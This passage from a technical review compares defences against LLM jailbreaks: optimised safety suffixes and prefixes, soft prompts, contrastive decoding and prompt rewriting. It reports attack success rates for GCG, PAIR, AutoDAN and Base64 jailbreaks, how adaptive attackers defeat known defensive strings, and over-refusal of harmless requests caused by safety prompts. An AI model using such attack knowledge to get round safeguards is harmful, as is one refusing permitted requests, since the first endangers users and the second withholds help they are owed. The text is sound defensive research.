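Mo and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Vicuna-7B. Smaller values lowered the success rates of three attacks but also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A longer prefix also gave more protection, though they warn that an overly long one might make the model less useful.

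### Why neither is a strict minimax problem

Zhou and colleagues describe their objective as minimax, like the worst-attack objective in the section on optimisation. Mo and colleagues call theirs "min-min" in one place and "min-max" in another. With the loss used here, a strict minimax problem would be

$$\min_{s} \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}, s).$$

Both methods have the attacker minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ instead. If the model could give only two replies, the harmful one and the refusal, the two goals would be equivalent, because making one reply more likely would make the other less likely. But a language model can give a vast number of replies, so the goals can diverge.

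Suppose that under one jailbreak, the model gives the chosen harmful reply with probability 0.30 and the chosen refusal with probability 0.50. Under a second, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, and the other 0.85 is spread over different replies. The attacker prefers the first jailbreak because the attacker's loss is lower (1.20 against 2.30). The defender's loss is higher under the second (3.00 against 0.69), so a strict minimax search would train on the second.

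Which choice is better depends on the other 85% of replies. If they are harmful answers in different words, RPO and PAT would miss the more dangerous jailbreak. If they are gibberish, a strict minimax search would optimise against an input that does no damage. Separate objectives can therefore be reasonable. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) recommends them for training classifiers, because the usual approach of having both sides optimise the same convenient proxy for error produces weak attacks and no guarantee of robustness. But the probability of one fixed harmful reply is also a proxy, because an attacker who wants useful instructions won't care how they begin.

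Solving a minimax problem gives an upper limit on the defender's loss under every attack in the set, whereas solving RPO's nested problem gives the defender's loss only under the attack that the simulated attacker selects.

### RPO's results

Zhou and colleagues first tested their suffix on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, using the same three kinds of attack as in the search. They used the classifier Llama Guard to determine whether each attack succeeded. Each cell shows the ASR without the suffix, then with it.

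| Model | PAIR | GCG | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% / 16% | 58% / 0% | 79% / 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% / 6% | 34% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% / 6% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The tokens were chosen for another company's model, yet they cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%, a fall far too large to be chance. Part of that fall didn't need a search, since showing GPT-4 a few examples of refusals cut the same attack's success rate to 10%. The starting rate also depends heavily on the test. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues reported that the strongest attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 92% to 6%.

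The suffix failed most clearly against the hand-written jailbreak on Vicuna, which still worked on 70% of requests even though it was among the attacks used in the search. Having a model rephrase the request first reduced the jailbreak's success rate to 15%, so it isn't an especially hard attack to stop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna had too little safety training to respond to the suffix. On this view, the suffix can only strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse.

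The choice of model for the search may also have contributed. The hand-written jailbreak never succeeded on Llama-2-7B, even without a defence. The selection step keeps whichever attack makes a harmful reply most probable on that model, so it may rarely have selected this jailbreak. If so, the search did little to optimise the suffix against an attack that was very effective on Vicuna. Searching over several models would be one way to test this.

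HarmBench, a larger benchmark with 400 harmful requests, gave much less impressive results. For GPT-4, the success rates were:

| Attack | In the search? | Without suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| PAIR | Yes | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| TAP | No | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| PAP | No | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| Few-shot | No | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| AutoDAN | No | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Average | | 19.2% | 15.7% |

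Most of the improvement is against GCG. Across the other five attacks, the average fell only from 18.6% to 17.0%. The suffix did better on Vicuna, where the average over all six fell from 48.0% to 29.6%, and on GPT-3.5, where it fell from 27.2% to 18.5%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to new attacks and new kinds of request, such as those involving copyright. New attacks can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR was one of the attacks used in the search and its success rate on GPT-4 fell by only 2.6 percentage points. That is about ten requests if the test covered all 400, and the paper has no error bars, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the cost of running the models. Differences in the requests, the stored attack prompts and the judge could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A developer with a product like GPT-4 should probably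 expect a result between those on the two benchmarks, which are far apart.

The suffix made the models somewhat less useful. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of ten, Vicuna's score fell from 6.57 to 5.96, GPT-3.5's from 8.32 to 7.81, Llama-2's from 6.18 to 6.05 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most two percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals, which is a little surprising because the search never used a harmless request. However, models sometimes commented on the suffix. When asked why cats rub against people's legs, one model answered the question but also mentioned an apparent typing error at the end of the message. This happened mainly with short questions, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer inputs, since strong jailbreaks tend to be long. An attacker who knew this rule could try to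 avoid the suffix by keeping the message short.

### PAT's results

Mo and colleagues optimised one prefix for Vicuna-7B and another for Llama-2-7B, then tested each on its own model with five attacks. On Vicuna, the prefix cut the attacks' average success rate from 70.8% to 1.8%. The next best defence, which changes how the model selects tokens, cut it to 4.2%. Only one of the five attacks was of the kind used in the search, so the protection extended to kinds of attack that the search hadn't used.

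On Llama-2, the optimised prefix lowered the average from 32.6% to 0.8%. A hand-written system prompt that told the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness and to refuse unsafe requests lowered it to 1.4%. The search seems to have added little protection on a model that already followed safety instructions, but the optimised prefix reduced usefulness less, with an MT-Bench score of 6.78 compared with 6.60 for the hand-written prompt.

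The same hand-written prompt appears to have had no effect on Vicuna. All five attacks have the same success rates with and without it, to the percentage point, which would be unlikely after any change to the input. The table may contain an error, so the comparison with hand-written prompts on Vicuna is hard to trust.

The success rates also depend on how Mo and colleagues scored responses. For three of the attacks, they counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the phrases on a list that included "Sorry", "I cannot", "Hello" and "It seems". A harmful answer that began with "Hello" would count as blocked, and a meaningless reply with none of the phrases would count as a success. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The 1% success rate for PAIR on Vicuna therefore excludes any harmful response that GPT-4 rated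 9. The undefended model was scored the same way, so the fall from 79% is real, but part of it could come from the prefix making harmful answers vaguer rather than preventing them.

On Vicuna, PAT's effect on usefulness looks better than RPO's. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.55 to 6.68, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 51.2% to 50.9%. Mo and colleagues found that scores rose for coding and reasoning and fell for science and humanities, and concluded that the prefix improves the model's logical abilities. A rise of 0.13 on a ten-point scale, from one prefix and with no measure of variation between runs, is weak evidence for that, and it is safer to conclude that the prefix did no clear damage.

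Mo and colleagues optimised a third prefix on two sizes of Vicuna together and used it on OpenAI's models. On GPT-4, it reduced the average success rate over the five attacks from 15.2% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 9.32 to 8.77, a much larger loss than the 0.12 that RPO's suffix caused. This makes it less clear that the benign loss explains the contrast with RPO on Vicuna, where RPO lowered the score by 0.61 points. The benign loss rewards good answers from the models in the search, and a string that leaves Vicuna's answers intact may still disturb another model's. With only one string per method, a difference of this size could also be due to luck.

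Neither study tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is where over-refusal is most likely. Search-engine questions and multiple-choice exams contain few such requests. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a weak point of both methods. It reports that fixed strings and fixed vectors do worse than its own defence on ambiguous harmless requests and on models with little safety training.

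The transfer results suggest that the prefixes aren't entirely specific to one model. A prefix optimised on Llama-3-8B reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%, though protection was best when the developer used the same model for the search and for deployment. The prefix for OpenAI's models also worked against five kinds of hand-made jailbreak. On GPT-3.5, for instance, it cut the success rate of requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, from 32% to 2%. Mo and colleagues guess that the prefix carries over to other languages and encodings because it isn't plain English.

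### When the attacker knows the string

Most of these results come from attacks that somebody prepared without the defensive string in place. Mo and colleagues think this is the realistic case. They argue that developers can keep a prefix secret, and that robustness to an attacker who knows everything is an ideal rather than a practical goal. They nevertheless ran a test in which the attacker had both the model's weights and the prefix:

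| Attack | Vicuna-7B: no defence | Vicuna-7B: PAT, prefix unknown | Vicuna-7B: PAT, prefix known | Llama-2-7B: PAT, prefix known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 13% |

On Vicuna, the average success rate over these four attacks rose from about 2% to 25%. The undefended average was 75%, so the prefix still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but a developer who expected a 2% success rate would greatly underestimate the risk if the prefix leaked. If a search takes only hours, the developer could replace a leaked prefix quickly, but only after discovering the leak.

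Attack success rates changed much less in the equivalent test of RPO's suffix. When Zhou and colleagues let the attacker optimise with the suffix in place, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. Both stayed at 0% on Llama-2. Optimising a GCG string for 500 steps generally wasn't enough to break the suffix.

The obvious explanation is that RPO's search generated new PAIR attacks against the current suffix, whereas PAT's search used only an optimised string as its attack. This fits the PAIR figures, which rose by 4 percentage points under RPO and by 20 under PAT. It fits the GCG figures less well, because PAT's search did include an attack of that type, and GCG still rose from 1% to 23%.

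Some of the gap may come from the judges. Zhou and colleagues noticed that PAIR could elicit agreeable replies that contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard should count such a reply as safe, but Mo and colleagues' list of phrases would count it as a successful GCG attack if it contained none of the phrases. PAIR was also run differently in the two tests. RPO's test used 30 parallel attempts with up to three rounds each, while PAT's used five iterations and a stronger attacking model.

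With an informed attacker, PAIR succeeded on about a fifth of requests under both PAT and RPO, so these results don't show that RPO is the more robust method. The ordinary test understated PAIR's success rate by a factor of about 20 for PAT and hardly at all for RPO. Ordinary tests can also understate the risk when developers train the model itself against an attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports generally higher success rates for adaptive attacks than for stored attack prompts.

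Another disadvantage of a fixed string is that an attacker can keep varying a rejected request while the defence stays the same. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, use a small model that rewrites each incoming message and keeps learning during deployment. When the protected model refuses an input, their system treats that input as an attack and adjusts the rewriter to make refusals of similar inputs more likely. In one of their tests against AutoDAN, the rate of harmful output, as judged by Llama Guard, was 67% without a defence, 40% with a fixed rewriter and 23% with one that kept learning. Mistaken refusals of harmless questions also count as attacks and could make the rewriter drift towards refusal, so Kaneko and colleagues mix in old harmless examples to prevent this.

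### RPO's theoretical claims

Zhou and colleagues also claim that optimising their objective is guaranteed to improve robustness, "even on unseen instructions and attacks". If true, this would matter more than any of the success rates above. They support the claim with four formal results, but the results as printed don't establish it.

The experiments score each reply with a reward between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfectly safe. Let $\tau$ be the attacker used in the search. For a given request, let $u_\tau$ be the undefended model's reward under $\tau$'s most damaging attack, and $d_\tau$ the defended model's. Zhou and colleagues measure protection as $d_\tau - u_\tau$, which they call Diff, and add it up over requests.

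The paper defines the reward of the defended model as a maximum over attacks of a minimum over the same attacks, but the outer maximum should be over suffixes. As written, the outer maximum has no effect, so the defended and undefended rewards are equal and the protection is always zero. Everything below assumes the corrected definition.

The first proposition, which is printed without a proof, is that protection is never negative on the requests and attacks used in the search. This would hold if the search could add nothing and always found the best option, because the best option can't be worse than adding nothing. But RPO always adds 20 tokens, tests a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, and optimises the probability of a refusal instead of the reward. A suffix could therefore in principle make the model less safe, although none of the reported attack success rates went up.

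A lemma then extends the claim to new requests. According to the lemma, with $n$ requests in the search, the chance that the measured protection exceeds the true protection by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. This is a standard bound for a suffix chosen in advance, but RPO's protection is measured on the same requests that the search used to choose the suffix, which is the error described in the last section. The proof treats each request's result as independent of the others. That would be correct if every request had its own best suffix, but RPO uses one suffix for all of them. Even where the bound applies, 25 requests give a margin of about 24 percentage points at 95% confidence.

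The more serious trouble starts with a new attacker, $\zeta$. The third result is a lower bound on protection:

$$\mathrm{Diff}(\zeta) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Diff}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\text{requests where } u_\zeta < u_\tau\}.$$

The last term counts the requests on which the new attacker does more damage to the undefended model. It has a plus sign, so the guaranteed protection grows as the new attacker gets stronger. The accompanying text instead warns that protection may degrade against a stronger attacker, which is surely what one should expect.

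The plus sign comes from the definition of $\mathrm{Diff}(\zeta)$, which is $d_\tau - u_\zeta$. This compares the defended model under the old attacker with the undefended model under the new one. The defended model never meets the new attacker at all. An invented example with one request shows the effect:

| Reward | Old attacker $\tau$ | New attacker $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.4 | 0.1 |
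| Defended model | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The suffix has a value of 0.5 against the old attacker and only 0.1 against the new one. The printed definition gives $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the suffix appears to have become more valuable when it actually became less effective.

The inequality is also false under its own definition. In this example, the right-hand side is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, but two rewards can differ by at most 1. The proof correctly derives the sum of the differences $u_\tau - u_\zeta$, but then replaces each difference with 1 or 0, as though the new attacker were always either completely stronger or exactly equal. The inequality also fails for weaker attackers. If the new attacker left the undefended model with a reward of 0.6, the definition would give 0.3, which is below the supposed lower bound of 0.5.

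The final theorem combines the last two results and inherits their faults. Its bound on protection for new requests and a new attacker is

$$\mathrm{Diff}(\tau) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + n\,p,$$

where $\mathrm{Diff}(\tau)$ is the protection measured in the search, $\delta$ is the chance of error and $p$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger on a random request. With 25 requests and $p = 0.1$, the last term alone is 2.5. An average over requests should contribute $p$ here, not $np$, but correcting that would still leave a formula in which stronger attackers improve the guarantee.

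Two weaker statements hold, but only for attacks in the set used by the search. If the search found the best suffix, and leaving the prompt unchanged was an option, the suffix can't have reduced the worst-case reward on the requests and attacks in the search. And if a new attacker can use only attacks from that set, the defended model's worst-case reward on those requests is at least as high as it was under the old attacker, because removing attacks can't lower the minimum.

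As with any other prompt, a developer still has to test the finished suffix on fresh examples to estimate how well it works on new requests. If 6 of 100 independent attacks succeeded, the developer could be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 12%.

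## Experiments that learn safety prompts as vectors

RPO and PAT have to test candidate tokens one by one, because they can only replace whole tokens. A soft prompt, made of learned vectors instead of tokens, avoids this problem because an optimiser can change its numbers by any amount. Training repeats a single step, called gradient descent, and changes only the prompt:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

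Here $\theta$ contains every number in the prompt, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. For a prompt of 100 vectors with 4,096 numbers each, one step adjusts all 409,600 numbers.

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) used the same loss to train soft prompts and to search for token suffixes on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model from 2025. The soft prompts' results changed smoothly during training, while the token search advanced in jumps. With the best soft prompt, the share of harmful requests that the model answered was 3.9 percentage points lower than with a hand-written instruction, and over-refusal was 4.0 points lower. With the best suffix from an unrestricted token search, these figures were 2.8 and 3.6 points lower than with the hand-written instruction.

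Soft prompts have practical disadvantages besides the problem with text-only APIs. A developer can't paste one into a different model, the way Zhou and colleagues did with RPO's suffix, and people can't review one by reading it. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained 24 soft prompts, each starting from a written one, then replaced every vector with the nearest token. This gave back the original text in 18 cases and nearly the same text in the other six, so a reviewer would see the old prompt even though the model's behaviour had changed.

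### Why safety prompts also block harmless requests

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know how written safety prompts work before trying to improve them. The prompts might help models recognise harmful queries they would otherwise miss, or models may already recognise these queries and the prompts just make refusal more likely.

To test this, they had GPT-3.5 write 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as constructing a false narrative and constructing a bridge. They gave the questions to eight 7-billion-parameter chat models, with one of three safety prompts or none. For each query they recorded the *hidden state* at the last input token, which is the list of numbers the model's top layer produces just before the reply begins. They plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which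 data vary most.

Even without a safety prompt, a straight line could largely separate the harmful queries from the harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both kinds of query in similar directions, towards states in which the model refused more often, but didn't noticeably improve the separation.

The models' behaviour fits this account. Llama-2's official safety prompt cut the share of harmful queries that Orca-2 answered from 54% to 2%, but raised the share of harmless queries that Llama-2-chat refused from 4% to 21%. (The 21% seems to count every query refused at least once in 20 tries, since only 5.6% of individual responses were refusals.) Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern in newer models, where prompts changed the readiness to refuse ($c$) much more than the separation ($d'$).

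The internal evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. The claim about separation is based on inspecting plots whose two dimensions capture only 23% to 55% of the variation, depending on the model. The queries were also clear-cut, because Zheng and colleagues discarded pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused. Models may separate ambiguous requests less well, in which case a safety prompt could help more.

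### How DRO works

Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), a method from Zheng and colleagues, trains a soft prompt to push harmful queries further towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. It is meant to improve on a written prompt that pushes every query towards refusal.

A *refusal direction* is a direction in the space of hidden states along which refusal becomes more likely. Researchers often find one by comparing the hidden states of refused and accepted inputs, as in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) requires that adding a candidate direction make the model refuse even harmless prompts, and that removing it stop the model from refusing harmful ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) learned such directions by gradient descent on Gemma 2 and other models, and found that adding one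 to harmless inputs induced refusals.

DRO estimates its direction from the model's own responses. It first reduces the hidden state $x$ to four numbers, $g(x) = V^\top(x - a)$, where $V$ holds the first four principal components and $a$ centres the data. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts how often the model refuses. This gives each query a refusal score,

$$f_r(x) = w_r^\top g(x) + b_r,$$

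and $w_r$ is the refusal direction. Let $x_0$ be a query's hidden state under the original written prompt and $x_\theta$ its hidden state under the soft prompt. With $\Delta = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0)$, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

where $l$ is 1 for a harmful query and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Before training, $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every query. If the prompt then raises a query's refusal score by 2, the loss falls to 0.13 if the query is harmful and rises to 2.13 if it is harmless.

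The full objective has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_h + \beta\,\frac{\lVert U^\top (x_\theta - x_0)\rVert^2}{n}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_h$ has the same form as $\mathcal{L}_r$ but uses a harmfulness score instead of a refusal score. The last term, with $\beta = 0.001$, penalises movement in the $n-4$ directions that $g$ ignores (the columns of $U$). It is meant to protect the information that the model needs to write a good answer. Because the loss depends only on hidden states, training needs no example replies. Zheng and colleagues trained on their 200 queries for 160 steps of gradient descent.

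### DRO's results

They compared DRO with ordinary prompt tuning, which trains the same vectors to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The figures below are averages over the eight models, with training started from Llama-2's official prompt.

| Measure | No prompt | Written prompt | Prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
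| Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| The same AdvBench requests with GCG strings | 54.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Win rate on general instructions, AlpacaEval | 65.9% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% |

DRO also reduced refusals on 100 new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%, so a general shift towards refusal can't explain the drop in harmful output.

Much of the average gain comes from Mistral-Instruct-v0.1, which went from answering 62% of harmful requests on AdvBench to 6%. Among the other models, the average fell from 2.9% to 0.7%, so the written prompt had left most of them little room to improve. The GCG strings are also an easy test, because the attacker had optimised them on Llama-2-chat without DRO's prompt in place.

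Removing parts of the loss supports the diagnosis. Without $\mathcal{L}_r$, the models answered 10.0% of AdvBench requests, almost the same as with the written prompt, even though training still rewarded them for distinguishing harmful queries from harmless ones. Removing $\mathcal{L}_h$ made little difference. Removing the penalty on other directions left the models safe but cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 52.6%.

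Zheng and colleagues conclude that DRO doesn't harm general performance. That holds for the prompt in the table, but with a shorter starting prompt the win rate fell from 62.6% to 59.6%, and with Mistral's official prompt it fell from 63.0% to 61.8%. These losses are modest and may partly be noise, since each model was tested on 100 instructions.

### Two opposite prompts

In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train two soft prompts instead of one. The *safeguarding prompt* promotes safe replies. The *adversarial prompt* makes the model comply with every request, and is used only to show which tokens a harmful reply would use. They call the training method Opposite Prompt Optimization (OPO) and generating text with both prompts Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD).

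The training data consist of 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, each with three sampled responses. Let $HR$ be the harmful instructions paired with refusals, $HA$ the harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, and $S$ the harmless instructions with their responses. The safeguarding prompt minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{SP} = -\mathbb{E}_{HR}[\log P(y_t)] - \mathbb{E}_{HA}[\log(1-P(y_t))] - \mathbb{E}_{S}[\log P(y_t)],$$

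where $P(y_t)$ is the probability of the response's next token given everything before it. The adversarial prompt's loss swaps $HR$ and $HA$.

At each step of a reply, the model processes the conversation twice, once with each prompt. Each pass gives every token a *logit*, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. ACD combines them as

$$\text{logit}_{ACD} = \text{logit}_S - \alpha \cdot \text{logit}_A,$$

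with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the experiments. Here is an invented example with three possible first tokens for the reply to a harmful request:

| Token | Safeguarding logit | Adversarial logit | Combined logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 39% | 81% |
| Sure | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 47% | 8% |
| The | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14% | 11% |

With the safeguarding prompt alone, "Sure" is the most likely token. It is even more likely with the adversarial prompt, so after the subtraction "Sorry" scores much higher than "Sure".

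The subtraction can also raise the score of bad tokens. A meaningless token with logits of −1 and −8 would get a combined score of 3.0 and rank above "Sorry". This risk grows with $\alpha$, and Zhang and colleagues found that safety rises and then falls as $\alpha$ increases. They recommend 0.4 or 0.5.

If both prompts give identical logits on a harmless request, the rule halves them all. The top token stays the same, but a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% becomes one of 75% and 25%. The tests in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, always took the top token, so they wouldn't reveal any harm from this extra randomness. A developer who samples tokens at random should check for such harm.

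### What the second prompt adds

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of harmful requests, with ChatGPT as the judge. The average share of harmless responses was 71.4% with a written safety prompt and 92.4% with ACD. But contrasting the written prompt with no prompt gave 85.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on learned vectors.

Models with little or no safety training improved the most. A version of Llama 2 trained without safety examples went from 50.4% to 92.2% harmless responses, while Vicuna-13B went from 92.2% to 97.2%, below the 97.6% it reached with the simpler contrast. The official chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 already gave 98% to 100% harmless responses with the written prompt, so these tests can't show whether ACD would help a well-trained model with harder requests.

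Jailbreaks were a harder test. Zhao and colleagues found that, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, ACD raised the share of harmless responses from 21% to 75% against a role-play jailbreak and from 44% to 96% against one that discourages refusals.

The models became slightly less useful on average, but the effect varied. Across three models, the win rate against an older OpenAI model stayed the same for one, rose by one point for another and fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco-7B. The tests used general instructions and factual questions, so they provide little evidence about how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

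Training both ACD prompts takes under three minutes per model, according to Zhao and colleagues. During generation, ACD needs two passes for every token, which roughly doubles the computation of each reply. A DRO prompt adds no computation because it has the same length as the text it replaces. ACD also needs access to the logits at every step, which rules out most hosted models.

### Repeating the results on a newer model

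Dherin and colleagues reran DRO on Gemma 3 1B with 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests kept for the final test. They left out $\mathcal{L}_h$ and multiplied the loss on harmless queries by a weight $\rho$, for which they tried 16 values between 0 and 5,000. Some of the results were:

| Prompt | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Written instruction | 13.8% | 19.6% |
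| DRO, $\rho = 0$ | 0.2% | 61.5% |
| DRO, $\rho = 5$ | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| DRO, $\rho = 500$ | 21.9% | 11.9% |

The first two rows reproduce the behavioural part of Zheng and colleagues' diagnosis. The written instruction lowers $c$ from 0.28 to −0.12 but raises $d'$ only from 1.82 to 1.95. DRO with $\rho = 5$ raises $d'$ to 2.59, so this model also shows DRO's main result, a reduction in both harm and over-refusal.

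The size of that improvement is less certain. For each weight, Dherin and colleagues report the checkpoint (saved version of the prompt) that scored best on the test set, which favours checkpoints that did well by chance. Only $\rho = 5$ gave a statistically significant improvement on both measures, and the confidence intervals reflect variation between five runs on the same requests, so they leave out variation between requests. Of the 137 checkpoints that improved both measures on validation data, 88 also did so on the test data. The sweep did not include $\rho = 1$, the weight in the original method.

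Dherin and colleagues' own soft prompts were more consistent but improved less. Their loss needs no refusal direction. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the safety instruction, at the last token of the query:

$$\lambda = \frac{\langle A_{\text{safe}}, A_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the instruction has almost no effect, provided the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, as they did in practice. Training increases $\lambda$ on harmful queries and holds it near 1 on harmless ones. Ten of the 11 promising checkpoints (91%) also did well on the test data, compared with 64% for DRO. But five of the 11 came from the last 25 steps of a single training run, so those five are hardly independent.

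Other findings haven't been repeated in this way. Dherin and colleagues didn't remeasure how well hidden states separate harmful from harmless queries, and they tested DRO only on the 1-billion-parameter model, without jailbreaks. The newest models in Zhang and colleagues' ACD results are from the 2024 Llama 3 family. Longer soft prompts may also be harder to train reliably. When Dherin and colleagues optimised every vector of a longer instruction, the prompt overfitted the validation requests and over-refusal rose on the test set. Training only a short suffix, or penalising movement away from the original embeddings, reduced the problem.

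## Experiments in which a language model rewrites the prompt

A developer who wants a readable prompt, or who has no access to the model's weights, can have a second language model read the current prompt's failures and rewrite the prompt. CRISP, the certified search for guardrail prompts, rewrites prompts this way.

### One round of rewriting

Suppose a garden shop's chatbot has the instruction "Do not discuss hazardous products." The developer tests it on eight harmless questions and four harmful ones. The chatbot refuses all four harmful questions, including one from a customer who wants to poison a neighbour's dog. It also refuses four of the harmless ones, including one from a customer who asks how long to keep a dog off the lawn after using weedkiller and one from a customer who wants to throw away old slug pellets.

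The optimiser sends the instruction and the four mistaken refusals to the rewriting model and asks it to diagnose them. The model writes that these customers were trying to use or dispose of a product safely, and that the instruction makes no exception for them. It then proposes "Explain how to use, store and dispose of products safely. Decline if the customer wants to harm a person, an animal or property." With the new instruction, the chatbot answers seven of the harmless questions and still refuses all the harmful ones, so the optimiser keeps the instruction. The only harmless question the chatbot now refuses is about rat traps, apparently because the customer wants to harm an animal. The next round would start from that failure.

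The rewriting model might also have proposed something more permissive:

| Instruction | Harmless questions answered | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original: don't discuss hazardous products | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Revised: explain safe use, decline if harm is intended | 7 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Permissive: answer every question about our products | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 |

An optimiser that counted only answers to harmless questions would choose the permissive instruction.

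### What the rewriting model reads

Optimisers differ in how much information about earlier attempts they give the rewriting model. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes OPRO as giving it a list of earlier prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and a few examples of the task. For the garden shop, the model would see scores of 0.50 for the original instruction and 0.88 for the revised one, and would have to infer from the wording what had helped. The permissive instruction would be at the end of the list with a score of 1.00, and nothing would indicate that the chatbot had helped with harmful requests.

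In ProTeGi, a method from 2023, a language model uses a sample of errors to describe in writing what is wrong with the prompt, then edits the prompt to fix it. This criticism works a little like a gradient, because it suggests a direction for the next change. ProTeGi also keeps several good prompts at a time, so one bad edit doesn't ruin the search.

Evolutionary methods keep a larger population of prompts. They paraphrase prompts at random, combine two good ones into a new one, and discard the weakest. In the simplest versions, the rewriting model gets no information about failures, so the search relies on testing many candidates.

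GEPA combines evolution with written reflection. The rewriting model reads a record of each step in a task, including the steps that failed, and explains what to change. GEPA then compares prompts on each example separately and keeps any prompt that does best on at least one, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on some. Mukherjee and Tanjim point out that this Pareto comparison keeps the pool of prompts varied, but is made between examples, not between objectives such as usefulness and safety.

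In the garden shop example, if the optimiser tests only the harmless questions, the permissive instruction does at least as well as the revised one on all of them, so GEPA drops the revised one. If the harmful questions also count as examples, the revised instruction does better on two of them, so GEPA keeps both instructions in the pool.

MIPROv2 relies less on repeated rewriting. A language model writes a varied set of instructions, and a statistical model uses the results so far to predict which ones are worth testing next.

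### Survival of the Safest

All these optimisers maximise whatever score the developer provides, so the simplest way to include safety is to add it to the score. For the garden shop, the revised instruction scores higher than the permissive one when refusing harmful questions counts for more than a fifth of the total. *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighted sum of this kind, but also gives the rewriting model separate criticism for each objective. One critic looks for mistakes in the task, while the other looks for cases where the model helped with a malicious request and suggests how to make the prompt more secure.

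Their optimiser, SoS, works in five steps:

1. It writes 50 paraphrases of a simple starting prompt and keeps about 15.
2. It revises these prompts with criticism from one critic until the best score improves by less than 0.01.
3. It does the same with the other critic.
4. It combines pairs of prompts.
5. It ranks the results by the weighted sum and gives the developer the top five.

A search takes about 12,000 model calls. Between steps, SoS keeps a prompt if it has the best score on one objective among prompts whose scores on the other are within 0.00001 of each other. With a few dozen examples, scores that close are identical. SoS can therefore keep a prompt even when another prompt is better on both objectives.

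Sinha and colleagues compared SoS with four optimisers that maximise only task performance: PhaseEvo, PromptBreeder, InstructZero and APE (the Automatic Prompt Engineer). They measured safety on 150 harmful requests. Each cell shows the task score and then the safety score, and higher is better for both.

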